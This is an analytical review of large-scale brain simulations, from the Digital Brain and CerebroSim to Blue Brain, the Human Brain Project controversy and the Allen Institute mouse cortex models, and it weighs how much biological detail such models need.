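Each frame of a scan also gives only one number per voxel. The hundreds of thousands of neurons in a voxel can produce the same number in countless ways, with different cells firing at different times, so the fit leaves individual neurons almost unconstrained. The fitting adjusted settings for each voxel, and there are only thousands of voxels, so a statistical rule had to supply the differences between synapses. *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, a perspective article from the Fudan project, nonetheless refers to around 100 trillion connection parameters "which were estimated".

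Nobody could have done much better with the available data, because, as *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* points out, no method can observe the fine structure and activity of a whole human brain in a living person. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary published alongside the Digital Brain study, Wang and Aimone (2024) called it the first study at this scale to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, but wrote that its experiments could only "paint the brain in broad strokes". The model has about a twentieth of the brain's connections by their estimate of a quadrillion synapses, or about half by the lower estimate of 100 trillion.

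### CerebroSim

In September 2026 a group at Sun Yat-sen University, also in China, reached the 100 trillion. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. (The lead author, Guangnan Feng, is not the Jianfeng Feng of the Fudan project.)

They first estimated the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies, from a magnetic resonance scan, and assigned neurons to voxels in proportion to it. The cortex has 16 billion neurons in 18,432 voxels, or about 870,000 per voxel. The other regions have 70 billion neurons in 1,536 voxels, or about 46 million per voxel. The run used 18,432 nodes, the same as the number of cortical voxels, which suggests that the team chose the division into voxels partly to suit the computer.

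Diffusion imaging then supplied the odds of a connection. If D_ij is the measured strength of the pathway between voxel i and voxel j, the probability that a connection leaving i goes to j is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{D_{ij}}{\sum_k D_{ik}}$$

If a voxel had pathways of strength 6, 3 and 1 to three others, then 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its outgoing connections would go to them. Diffusion imaging cannot resolve single axons or show which end of a bundle sends the signal. It also doesn't show which of the 870,000 neurons in one voxel should connect to which in another, so the program assigns those connections at random.

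Inside each voxel the team placed a small standard circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron also receives random background spikes that stand in for input the model leaves out. The program draws each synapse's weight and transmission delay from a normal distribution, then keeps them fixed. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain. That is a fair reason, since they would have had to invent learning rules for 100 trillion synapses.

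The last part is a scheme for rebuilding synapses from a seed, much like the one described above. In tests, a more compact index cut memory use to 65 per cent of the baseline, and rebuilding the synapses cut it to 21.8 per cent. The team made these measurements on 144 nodes, with a network covering 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions. They do not state whether the 100-trillion-synapse run used the scheme. The run may not have needed it, because the whole-brain model required at least 4,608 nodes, which at 576 gigabytes each have 2.65 petabytes of memory in total. That is about 26 bytes per synapse, enough to store every one.

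CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1 per cent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used (about 2.2 × 10^18). This is normal for a spiking network. For each spike, the processor has to go to a different, scattered set of synapses, where it does a trivial sum and then waits for the next piece of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the links between processors have replaced arithmetic as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. The CerebroSim team's main advance was in managing this movement of data. When they enlarged the network along with the machine, which grew from 144 nodes to 18,432, the main part of the program kept 91 per cent of its efficiency.

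The biological evidence is much more limited. It consists of two plots showing when 5,638 neurons fired, one for a "normal" condition and one for an "epileptic" one. These neurons, about one in 15 million of those in the model, come from four voxels in the part of the cortex that handles touch. Feng and colleagues describe the normal plot as even and stable, and the epileptic plot as more irregular and clustered.

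Both plots come from the model. Feng and colleagues did not compare either with a recording from a patient or a healthy volunteer, so the plots show that the network can behave in two different ways, but not whether either resembles how a person's brain behaves. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans, and expect better models of blood flow to reduce it. A far smaller simulation could also have produced a plot of a few thousand neurons in one region.

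They suggest that the platform could help researchers study epilepsy and one day screen drugs. But several common epilepsy medicines work by blocking sodium channels, which the model's point neurons lack.

### Why fixed random weights hold nothing learned

A program can rebuild CerebroSim's synapses from a seed because they contain no information beyond the rule that generates them. The largest part of that rule is the matrix of pathway strengths between 19,968 voxels, which has about 400 million entries and fills 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The neuron counts, the standard circuit, the means and spreads of the bell curves and the seed add little. So a network that would take more than a petabyte to store contains less than about two gigabytes of information about any brain, whether or not the headline run rebuilt its synapses.

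A rule that draws synaptic weights at random leaves out what a person has learned. Suppose someone can finish a tune after hearing its first few notes. On the usual account, the cells that respond to those notes have strong synapses onto the cells for the notes that follow, because the person has heard them in that order before. In a network with randomly drawn weights, strong synapses fall wherever the random numbers put them. A different seed would give a different set of 100 trillion weights, and there would be no reason to prefer either set. Redrawing the weights in a living person's brain at random would destroy what that person had learned.

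Because the weights are also fixed, the network can't learn during a run. With plasticity, the program would have to store every changed weight, which it now avoids by using seeds. Speed would also be a problem. Wang and Aimone note that many neurological conditions develop over weeks and months, and at the Digital Brain's fastest rate, simulating 30 days would take more than five years.

Engineers use fixed random networks by feeding signals into one and training a separate output layer to interpret the resulting activity. All the learning in those systems happens in the output layer, which CerebroSim doesn't have. The Digital Brain has some advantage because its synapse strengths reflect a scan of a real person, but the scan records average activity in each voxel, which is far too coarse to contain a memory.

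### What the runs are for

The best defence of these simulations is that many of them are good tests of computers. RIKEN described the K computer run as a test of the computer. The team's improvements went into NEST, free software that neuroscientists also use for small models on laptops. With CerebroSim's method of passing spikes between processors, the whole program ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than with standard communication software, and CerebroSim's developers packaged the method so that other simulators can use it. Zanichelli and colleagues call the human-scale GPU runs feasibility studies, which seems right. Diesmann's prediction about exascale machines has also held up, at least for simple neurons.

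A much smaller model has done more to produce results that other scientists can check and build on. In 2014 Potjans and Diesmann published a circuit of about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, representing the tissue under one square millimetre of the surface of early sensory cortex. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) describes its simple design. The circuit has four layers, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory group, and an 8 × 8 table gives the probability of a connection from any group to any other. All the neurons are the same kind of point neuron, and the inhibitory ones differ only in the effect of their synapses, which are stronger by a constant factor. The full specification takes fewer than 400 lines of code.

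Making every neuron the same let Diesmann and his student study how the structure of the cortex shapes its activity without the added effects of differences between cells. The circuit became a standard test for new simulators and brain-inspired chips. Engineers run it to see whether they get the right activity, and how quickly. By March 2024, 52 published studies had used it as a building block. One group joined two copies to model how attention changes the responses of cells in visual cortex. Tomoki Fukai, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop that Plesser and colleagues describe, still considers it oversimplified because it has only one type of inhibitory cell.

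It also has more connections per neuron than either of the recent human-scale networks, as dividing the synapses by the neurons shows.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1 quadrillion | 10,000 | Cat visual cortex |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | Random |
| Potjans-Diesmann circuit, 2014 | 77,000 | 300 million | 3,900 | Averages for each layer of cortex |
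| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Human brain scans |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | Human brain scans |

The averages for the two recent models are low partly because most of their neurons are in the cerebellum, where real neurons have few synapses. The low averages still matter because reducing the number of connections to make room for more neurons can distort a network's activity. Potjans and Diesmann chose to model a square millimetre because a patch that size includes most of a neuron's local synapses.

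Wang and Aimone expect the next increases in computing power to go into simulating learning, branching neurons and random variation in synapses, which could require far more than today's machines can supply. Some groups have already chosen more detail over more neurons, including the team that in 2025 used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons.

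## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project dispute

When Markram wrote to IBM in 2009, he had been working for four years on the Blue Brain Project, a very different kind of simulation that used its computing power to model the inside of each neuron. Its best-known model has about 31,000 neurons, or one for every 2.8 million in CerebroSim. The project also led to the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European programme that hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott in 2014.

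### Activity that nobody put in

A modeller who wants a network to produce a slow rhythm can usually adjust its connections until it does. This shows that the network can produce the rhythm, but the cortex may do it differently. To avoid this kind of adjustment, the Blue Brain team planned to measure the shapes, ion channels and synapses of real cells, work out the rules by which cells connect, and assemble the pieces in a computer. If the parts and rules were right, realistic activity should appear by itself, since living cortex produces its activity from the same parts and rules. If it did not appear, some part or rule had to be wrong.

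This approach is attractive mainly because a match that nobody had tuned for would be much stronger evidence than the Digital Brain's match with the scan used to tune it.

Nobody has measured all the parts, but Markram argued that measurements of the cortex constrain one another, so a modeller can use the known ones to work out many of the missing ones. For example, published counts ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the number of synapses. When his team counted again in six animals, they got about 109,000.

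### A grain of rat cortex

In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch from the hind limb in two-week-old rats. The model has about 31,000 multi-compartment neurons and 37 million synapses.

To find out what kinds of cell the model should contain, the team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain and stained them. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape. The experts distinguished 55 shapes, and the team traced 1,009 of the classified cells in three dimensions. Slicing had cut off many branches, so a program added the missing ends to the tracings. It then made slightly varied copies of each cell. The researchers also sent standard pulses of current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns.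 Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 types of neuron. For each type, a program searched for a mixture of up to 13 classes of ion channel that made the model cell fire like the recorded ones. The team kept only the model cells that also responded correctly to stimuli left out of the search.

The wiring was harder because 55 shapes allow 3,025 possible pairings of sender and receiver, and experimenters had studied only a small number of them. By 2015 the team had a stricter rule than the one Seung had criticised. The program first found every place where an axon came close enough to another cell to form a synapse, about 638 million. Keeping all of them would have connected some cells to nearly every neighbour. Connected cells in real cortex usually share several synapses, so the program removed connections with too few contacts. It then removed others at random until the spacing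 of synapses along the axons matched real tissue, leaving about one contact in 17.

The team had even less data on synapse strength. They started from published conductances for nine of the 1,941 types of connection that the wiring rule produced. With these values the simulated responses were too small. The researchers concluded that the experiments had underestimated the conductances, and raised them until the responses matched. This took about a threefold increase for excitatory synapses and a twofold increase for inhibitory ones. They gave most other connections the average for a broad class, such as excitatory cells onto inhibitory cells.

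The team kept back some measurements to check the result.

| What the team compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Total synapses in the volume, including those from outside axons | 184 million predicted, 182 million estimated by electron microscopy |
| Cells containing certain marker proteins, at each depth | Correlation of 0.65 |
| Variability of synaptic responses from trial to trial | Correlation of 0.8 |
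| Size of the response in ten types of connection not used to set conductances | Correlation of 0.6 |

The synapse total is close, but it doesn't show which cells connect to which. A correlation of 0.6 means the model accounted for only about a third of the variation among the ten connection types.

### What the simulated cortex did

Only a fifth of the synapses on the model's cells come from other cells in the model. The model lacks the axons from elsewhere in the brain that form the rest, so the team kept the cells active by injecting a steady current.

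The best result came from varying calcium, which affects how readily synapses release neurotransmitters. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as the fluid around cells in a living brain. At the higher level, a simulated slice of about 140,000 neurons fired in bursts roughly once a second, as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium towards the living level, the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly, out of step with one another. The team then recorded from real slices at both levels and found the same change. Nobody had adjusted the model to produce this change, so the match is the kind of evidence the approach promised.

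The transition occurred because calcium affects excitatory and inhibitory synapses differently. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the balance between them about 3.5-fold toward inhibition. The transition occurred at slightly different calcium levels in models based on five different rats.

Markram and colleagues next tried to repeat experiments on living animals without changing any of the model's parameters, which they called "zero tweak". They imitated the flick of a whisker by activating 60 fibres from the thalamus. As in rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 ms, and inhibitory cells generally responded first. Fewer cells went quiet afterwards than in the experiment. The model also reproduced the division between "choristers", neurons that fire along with the rest of the population, and "soloists", which don't, though it had somewhat too many choristers.

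The team described these results as achieved "without parameter tuning", but that was true only of the network as a whole, because they had tuned the individual cells and synapses. They also kept the simulation close to the transition between the two kinds of activity when comparing it with living animals, because the effects they were looking for appeared only there. Choosing that state is a form of tuning, although adjusting a couple of settings gives a modeller far less freedom than adjusting thousands of synapses. Most of the agreement with experiments was qualitative, and many of those experiments had used adult animals or other parts of the cortex.

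Simple models had also anticipated some of the Blue Brain simulation's findings. In living cortex, neighbouring cells often fire independently even though they share many inputs. A theoretical model had shown in 2010 that inhibition can cancel the shared excitation, and the Blue Brain simulation produced the same effect. The effect appeared without being built in, which counts in the detailed model's favour, but explaining it had not required that much detail.

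The model left out glia, chemical modulation, long-term plasticity and the direct electrical links between some neurons. The closest it came to performing a task was a test of whether single neurons responded differently to inputs at two nearby points. Many did when the points were 150 micrometres apart.

### The larger models and the end of Blue Brain

Blue Brain researchers also worked on a full-scale model of a region of the rat hippocampus, which is important for memory. Their largest simulation extended the 2015 work to the whole touch area of a young rat's cortex except the part that serves the whiskers. It has 4.2 million multi-compartment neurons joined by 13.2 billion synapses. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes its structure, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro-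 and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its activity.

By then electron microscopists had mapped part of a mouse's cortex synapse by synapse, so Reimann and colleagues could compare their wiring rule with the map. The rule needed no correction for excitatory cells, or for where one class of inhibitory cell forms its synapses. It failed for two other inhibitory classes, one that tends to connect near the cell body and one that tends to connect to inhibitory cells. Isbister and colleagues rewired part of the model to match. In the new simulation, the inhibitory cells needed more outside input to reach their recorded firing rates, and the response to a stimulus grew in the upper layers and shrank slightly in the lower ones. Comparison with real tissue had exposed errors in the 2015 rule that affected the model's activity, as one would expect if the detail-first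 argument is right.

The team also did not change a parameter to improve the network's behaviour once they had fitted it to measurements of cells or synapses. This left ten free parameters, which set the strength and noisiness of input from the parts of the brain that the model left out.

The firing rates remain a weak point. Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons, so published averages from living animals are too high. Earlier researchers had estimated the true rates at 10 to 30 per cent of the published ones, and Isbister and colleagues aimed for that range. The full model stayed stable up to a target of 25 per cent, but at 30 per cent the whole network fired in bursts together. One of the journal's reviewers, whose comments appear with *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, wrote that this "could be called epileptic-like activity". Isbister and colleagues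 replied that their low rates agreed with the older estimate and with a later study of electrode recordings, but that study used the same model, so it is not independent support.

The reviewer also complained that only one figure showed activity across the whole region, and that the team had not simulated an animal performing a task or feeling a relevant touch. Most of the comparisons used responses to whiskers, although the modelled part of the touch area doesn't handle them. The researchers said that they had found no similar data for the region they modelled, and that their main aim was to build a resource for others to use. In their published assessment, eLife's editors called the results solid but noted that a much smaller portion of the model could probably have produced them.

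Readers learned relatively little more about the cortex from the extra scale, which is a serious criticism of it. The model has still been useful in other studies, including ones on how activity spreads between regions and how scalp recordings arise.

The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024), a review of the field's history, the project originally aimed to reconstruct a mouse's brain. After almost twenty years, its largest detailed simulation covered part of a rat's cortex.

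### The Human Brain Project and the open letter

In 2010 the European Commission invited proposals for "flagship" technology projects lasting ten years and costing about a billion euros each. In January 2013 it chose a project on the material graphene and the Human Brain Project, which Markram led from his institute in Lausanne. The Human Brain Project's backers promised insight into what makes us human, new treatments for brain diseases and new kinds of computer. More than 240 laboratories expected to take part.

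The Human Brain Project began in October 2013. In the spring of 2014, its three-person executive board published plans for the second phase that cut experimental neuroscience, ended research on non-human primates and closed the section on cognition, whose 18 lead scientists resigned. On 7 July, neuroscientists sent the Commission a protest, the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). It had 156 signatures at first (Neuroskeptic, 2014, *What's wrong with the Human Brain Project?*) and more than 750 by September.

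The signatories complained that the project had taken "an overly narrow approach" from the start and kept narrowing it, so that it would probably miss its goals. They also criticised its management as closed and inflexible, and asked for an independent, transparent review. If that failed, they wanted the Commission to give the money to individual researchers, and they pledged not to apply for the project's partner funding.

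Frégnac and Laurent (2014), two neuroscientists who had joined the project, argued in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that large simulations make little sense unless data constrain them and scientists use them to test precise hypotheses. They argued that Europe had neither the data nor the hypotheses. There was no connectome to guide the wiring and no common format for combining measurements from different laboratories. Supporters had pointed out that biologists once doubted the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project, unlike the Human Brain Project, had a well-defined goal and mostly technological problems.

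They also denied that the project could be "a CERN for the brain", as one of its directors had called it. Physicists built CERN, the particle laboratory near Geneva, to collect new experimental data and test hypotheses with shared instruments, whereas the revised brain project would mainly process existing data.

Other critics attacked the project's aim more directly. Peter Dayan, who ran the computational neuroscience unit at University College London, told the Guardian that building the capacity for a larger simulation of the human brain was "radically premature". Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, wrote in a statement published in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project "does not have a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

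Frégnac and Laurent also criticized the project's governance. The Commission had given nearly all control to one institution and three lead scientists, two of them on its staff. Only about €430 million of the budget was Commission money for the core team. Much of the rest had to come from scientists who raised their own grants and applied to join on the managers' terms. Some partners had not seen the draft agreement for the next phase, and few seemed to know about a plan for a private Swiss foundation to exploit the results commercially. The graphene project, by contrast, had all its section leaders on its board and caused little controversy.

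These two sets of complaints needed different remedies. A new board could restore the section on cognition but couldn't supply a connectome. Even scientists who agreed with Markram's approach had good reason to object to how he and his colleagues ran the project.

In a statement reprinted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's leaders said the protest had saddened them and invited the signatories to talk. The Commission defended the project's right to set its own scope but agreed to examine its management, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). In March 2015 an independent report found that the critics had been right, and an editorial in Nature's *Volume 519 Number 7544* called for changes to the project's governance and science. The project's board dissolved the three-person executive, and Markram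 lost control of the programme.

### Would a copy explain anything?

Frégnac and Laurent wrote that simulations and large databases "do not alone yield understanding". Prospect's *Are we living in the age of the brain?* (2014) made a similar point about wiring diagrams. Even if Blue Brain had produced an exact digital copy of a rat's cortex, neuroscientists might have been no closer to knowing what its billions of synapses do.

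Despite this objection, a copy is useful because a researcher can record every neuron in it, repeat a trial exactly, and run experiments that are impossible in living tissue. Isbister and colleagues used a model to study which cells drive the responses of the cortex's upper layers. They blocked the connections among upper-layer cells while leaving the cells active, which nobody can yet do in an animal. They found that those connections mattered about as much as input from layer 4, and that layer 5 mattered much less.

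But that knowledge came from changing one thing in the model and observing the effect, which only works if the model is right about that part. In 2015 the model's wiring of two classes of inhibitory cell was wrong, and nobody could have discovered this by experimenting on the model alone. Because most synaptic strengths have not been measured, there may be other errors of this kind. A simple model has the same problem, but there are fewer places to look for the mistake.

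### Simulators instead of a simulated brain

In *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019), Einevoll, Destexhe and eight colleagues replied to the charge that the simulations had no hypotheses to test. All ten worked in the Human Brain Project, and one, Felix Schürmann, was a senior member of Blue Brain. They distinguished a model, which is a set of equations with every parameter filled in, from a simulator, which is software that can run many different models. They wrote that the project's goal was mainly to build simulators.

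Einevoll and colleagues compared a simulator to calculus. Isaac Newton had one hypothesis about how masses attract each other and another about how forces change motion. The shape of a planet's orbit is not obvious from either, so he developed calculus to work it out. If the predicted orbits had been wrong, he could have changed the hypotheses and kept the calculus. Einevoll and colleagues argued that neuroscientists are in a similar position. They know fairly well how one neuron works, but they can't predict by reasoning alone how thousands of connected neurons will behave.

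Einevoll and colleagues also proposed that brain models, like weather forecasts, should be judged by how well they predict what instruments record: single spikes, voltages in the surrounding tissue, and electrical and magnetic signals outside the head. Requiring one model to match several of these signals at once would help with degeneracy, since parameters that fit one signal by luck are less likely to fit them all. They acknowledged that the link between single neurons and functional magnetic resonance imaging was still missing. The Fudan group later fitted the Digital Brain to functional magnetic resonance imaging data.

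The argument works as a defence of the software, which no more needs a theory of the brain than calculus needs a theory of planets. It is a weaker defence of Markram's promise to model a human brain. Newton also had only a few quantities to get right, whereas a cortical model has thousands of uncertain ones.

Einevoll and colleagues also dropped the claim, central to Markram's 2009 letter, that detail makes a model realistic. They noted that point neurons reproduce very well the spikes a cell fires when experimenters inject current into it. They wanted simulators for multi-compartment neurons, point neurons and firing-rate units, and thought the choice among them should depend on the question.

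The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million. It did not produce a simulated human brain, but it left behind EBRAINS, an online platform of brain atlases, data and simulators that other researchers can use. Frégnac later returned to the subject in an opinion piece on the website of his institute, NeuroPSI, titled *Le projet européen The Human Brain Project aurait-il pu mieux faire ?* ("Could the European Human Brain Project have done better?").

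In 2014 Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent suggested funding experiments along with theory. They noted that Europe's announcement had spurred the United States to start its own programme to develop better techniques for measuring brains. A project funded by the US government later produced the synapse-by-synapse map that exposed the errors in Blue Brain's wiring.

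## Mouse cortex models at two levels of detail

In 2010 Sejnowski suggested comparing Modha's and Markram's models directly to find out how much a network loses when its neurons are simple. But those models also differed in size, wiring and the animal they represented. A fair test needs two versions of one network, with the same cells and connections, that differ only in how they model each neuron. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle, built such a pair for the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

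### One visual cortex, built twice

Billeh and colleagues described both models in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data...* (Neuron, 2020). Each has about 230,000 neurons in a disc of cortex 845 micrometres in radius. A model of the thalamus turns any image or film into input. More than 100 different neuron models represent the 17 classes of neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and targets.

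In the detailed version, only the neurons within 400 micrometres of the centre have multiple compartments, about 52,000 cells or a little over a fifth of the disc. A ring of integrate-and-fire neurons surrounds them, because cells at the edge of a model lack neighbours and behave oddly.

The other version consists entirely of point neurons, but they are better than the plain integrate-and-fire cells of the human-scale simulations. According to the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling*, they were designed to reproduce the spike times of real neurons injected with current. The researchers removed the neurons' shape but kept much of the variety in how they fire.

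The detailed neurons are simplified too. They are "perisomatic" models, whose voltage-dependent ion channels sit at the cell body. According to the Allen Institute's *Perisomatic single neurons*, modellers built them from the recorded activity and traced shape of individual cells. Their branches are passive, so they carry voltage to the cell body, weakening and smoothing it on the way, but can't produce local spikes.

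Billeh and colleagues tuned the two versions separately because a synapse far out on a branch affects the cell body less than the same synapse would affect a point neuron. They scaled whole classes of connection at once, such as those from one type of inhibitory cell to the excitatory cells of one layer, until the simulated cells fired at about the rates recorded in awake mice. They then compared both versions with recordings on two measures: how strongly cells responded to moving stripes and how selective each cell was for the stripes' direction.

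The two versions performed similarly, but Billeh and colleagues limited that conclusion to the distribution of firing rates and the questions they had investigated. Some of the agreement arose because they had tuned both versions towards the same recorded rates. A distribution also shows only how many cells fire at each rate, not which cells fire or when.

The selectivity results are more informative, because to match them the researchers had to make connection strength depend on which directions the two cells preferred. An earlier Allen Institute model of layer 4 alone, with 45,000 neurons, also depended heavily on rules for connecting cells according to their responses to agree with recordings. When the researchers drastically simplified that model, it still reproduced many measurements satisfactorily, although the numbers fitted less well. For these visual responses, the wiring rules mattered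 more than the shape of the neurons.

Other researchers have since used the point-neuron version by itself. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* examines what happens when the movement in an animal's view changes suddenly. Some excitatory cells in the upper layers became more active and others less. The modellers could examine the currents reaching every neuron, and traced the split mainly to competition between visual input and inhibition from within the cortex. Point neurons are a reasonable choice for this question because it is about which cells influence which.

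### Copying one neuron with a deep network

Studies of single cells make the point neuron look much less adequate. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether a simulated neuron would fire, based on the spikes it received. They measured the neuron's complexity by the size of the network needed to do this.

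The researchers began with an integrate-and-fire cell with 100 synapses. They trained an artificial network with a single hidden unit on 5,000 seconds of the cell's simulated activity. Given the previous 80 ms of input, the network copied the cell almost perfectly. It learned positive weights for excitatory synapses and negative weights for inhibitory ones, and gave less weight to older spikes. The researchers could recover the cell's membrane time constant, the τ of the integrate-and-fire equation, from how quickly the weights shrank with the age of the spike.

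Next they tried to copy a multi-compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex, a large excitatory neuron with long branches reaching towards the surface. The model's branches are active and can produce calcium spikes near the top of the cell. Fully connected networks failed to copy it, however many layers or units the researchers tried. A network that applies the same filters at each moment in time succeeded. It had seven layers of 128 units and explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage at the cell body.

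For spikes, the researchers measured the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The deep network scored 0.991 on the pyramidal cell, and the single unit had scored 0.997 on the integrate-and-fire cell. These scores make the predictions look better than they are because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent produces two false spikes for every real one.

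Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a type of synaptic receptor. Its channel lets current through only if the sending cell has released its transmitter and the voltage at that spot on the receiving branch is already raised. Several active synapses close together can therefore have a much greater effect than the same number spread over the cell. The current also lasts tens of milliseconds, so the order and timing of the inputs matter. A point neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where on the cell they arrive.

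The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports a required depth of five to eight layers. When NMDA receptors were removed from the cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough. The deep network also performed well on inputs quite unlike its training data, so it had done more than memorize familiar patterns.

ELSC, the researchers' institute at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, summarised the result in its *In the Spotlight* by equating one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. Five layers of 128 units make 640, and seven make 896. These units are closer to firing-rate units than to spiking neurons, and the count is the size of a network that worked, so a better design might need fewer. Multiplying the count by the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would not give a meaningful measure of the brain's computing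 power. The experiment also copied a model of a neuron, so any errors in that model carry over to the result.

Human neurons may be harder to copy than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, compares artificial networks that copy layer 2/3 cells from the two species. Networks of the same width and depth predicted the human cells less accurately. The review attributes this to the human cells' larger and more complicated branches, and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. So a shortcut that works for mouse cortex may be less accurate in a human model.

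### Why both results can hold

The cells that Billeh and colleagues replaced had passive branches and synapses without NMDA receptors. The deep network was needed to copy the pyramidal cell only when that cell had NMDA receptors. Without them, one hidden layer was enough, even though the cell's branches could still produce calcium spikes. The visual cortex comparison therefore tested whether a neuron's shape matters when its branches do little more than pass signals along. It did not test the effect of NMDA receptors, which made the single neuron so hard to copy.

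The two studies also measured different things. Beniaguev and colleagues tested how well a model predicted one cell's spikes to the millisecond, while Billeh and colleagues compared firing rates and selectivity over thousands of cells. A model can do well on the second test and badly on the first. Tuning also helps with the second test, because a modeller can compensate for a missing effect in the branches by strengthening or weakening a class of connection, which is another case of degeneracy.

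A test on the Blue Brain model of rat cortex covers some of this gap, because that model's cells have NMDA receptors and active branches. Rössert and colleagues, in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2016), replaced each neuron in the model with a point neuron. They moved the synapses to the cell body, filtered the incoming current to imitate its passage along the branches, and fitted each point neuron to its detailed original. The simplified network agreed well with the detailed one in a range of simulated experiments, although it was slightly less excitable. But the researchers fitted the point neurons around one state of activity, resembling that of a living animal, and the fit may fail when the network moves far from that state.

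This is fairly strong evidence that point neurons can stand in for detailed ones in a network near its usual state, if modellers fit them to the cells they replace. It doesn't settle whether an animal needs the extra abilities of its neurons' branches, for example to learn which combinations of inputs matter. A network can have normal firing rates without doing anything useful. ELSC leaves open how much of a neuron's possible complexity the brain uses.

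A better test would start with a cortex model whose cells have active branches and NMDA receptors, and give it a task that may depend on them. The researchers would then remove those features, retune the network to match the original firing rates, and measure how much worse it performs. The retuning would show whether the loss came from the missing computation or from a badly adjusted network.

### Electrical signals outside the cells

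Point neurons are clearly the wrong choice for some questions. Electrodes between neurons pick up small voltages called local field potentials, which arise because current enters a cell in one place and leaves it in another. A point neuron is a single point in space, so its inward and outward currents cancel and it produces no such signal. Modellers can estimate the signal from point neurons by adding assumptions, but a model neuron with branches produces it directly.

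In 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues used the detailed version of the visual cortex model to simulate these signals and compared the results with recordings from mice. Changing the weights of synapses mainly affected the firing rates, while moving synapses to other positions on the branches mainly affected the pattern of currents in the tissue. They also had to add feedback from a higher area of the cortex to get a better match.

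A network can match an animal's spikes even when its synapses are in the wrong places. Detailed models are therefore useful for more than realism, because they can be checked against a second kind of measurement. How much detail a model needs depends on the question. A fitted point neuron is probably enough to study how a cell's inputs shape its preference for moving stripes, but studying what an electrode records between the cells, or how neighbouring synapses combine, requires a model that includes the cells' branches.

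### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, at a supercomputing conference in St Louis, a Japanese and American team presented a detailed simulation of the entire mouse cortex. Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo were the paper's lead authors, and Arkhipov's group at the Allen Institute took part. The model has about 9 million multi-compartment neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected areas. It ran on 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, over 90% of the machine.

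Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of biological time (GeekWire, 2025). Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. Each Fugaku node handled about 62 neurons. CerebroSim ran on a newer machine with more powerful nodes, each of which handled about 4.7 million point neurons.

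According to the Allen Institute's announcement, the Allen Cell Types Database supplied the properties of individual neurons, and the Allen Connectivity Atlas supplied the connections between areas. The atlas shows how strongly one region sends axons to another, but not which cell connects to which, so the modellers needed rules to place individual synapses. The simulated cortex was at rest, and the published film shows spikes across the areas in 1 per cent of the model's neurons.

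According to the *Publication* page from the makers of the Neulite simulator, those neurons are perisomatic models, the same type that Billeh and colleagues used. So the run used most of its computing power on branches that mainly pass voltage to the cell body. The evidence from visual cortex suggests that fitted point neurons might have produced similar firing rates with far less computation. Simulating the branches would be worth the extra computation if researchers used the model to predict field potentials, or later gave the branches their own ion channels.

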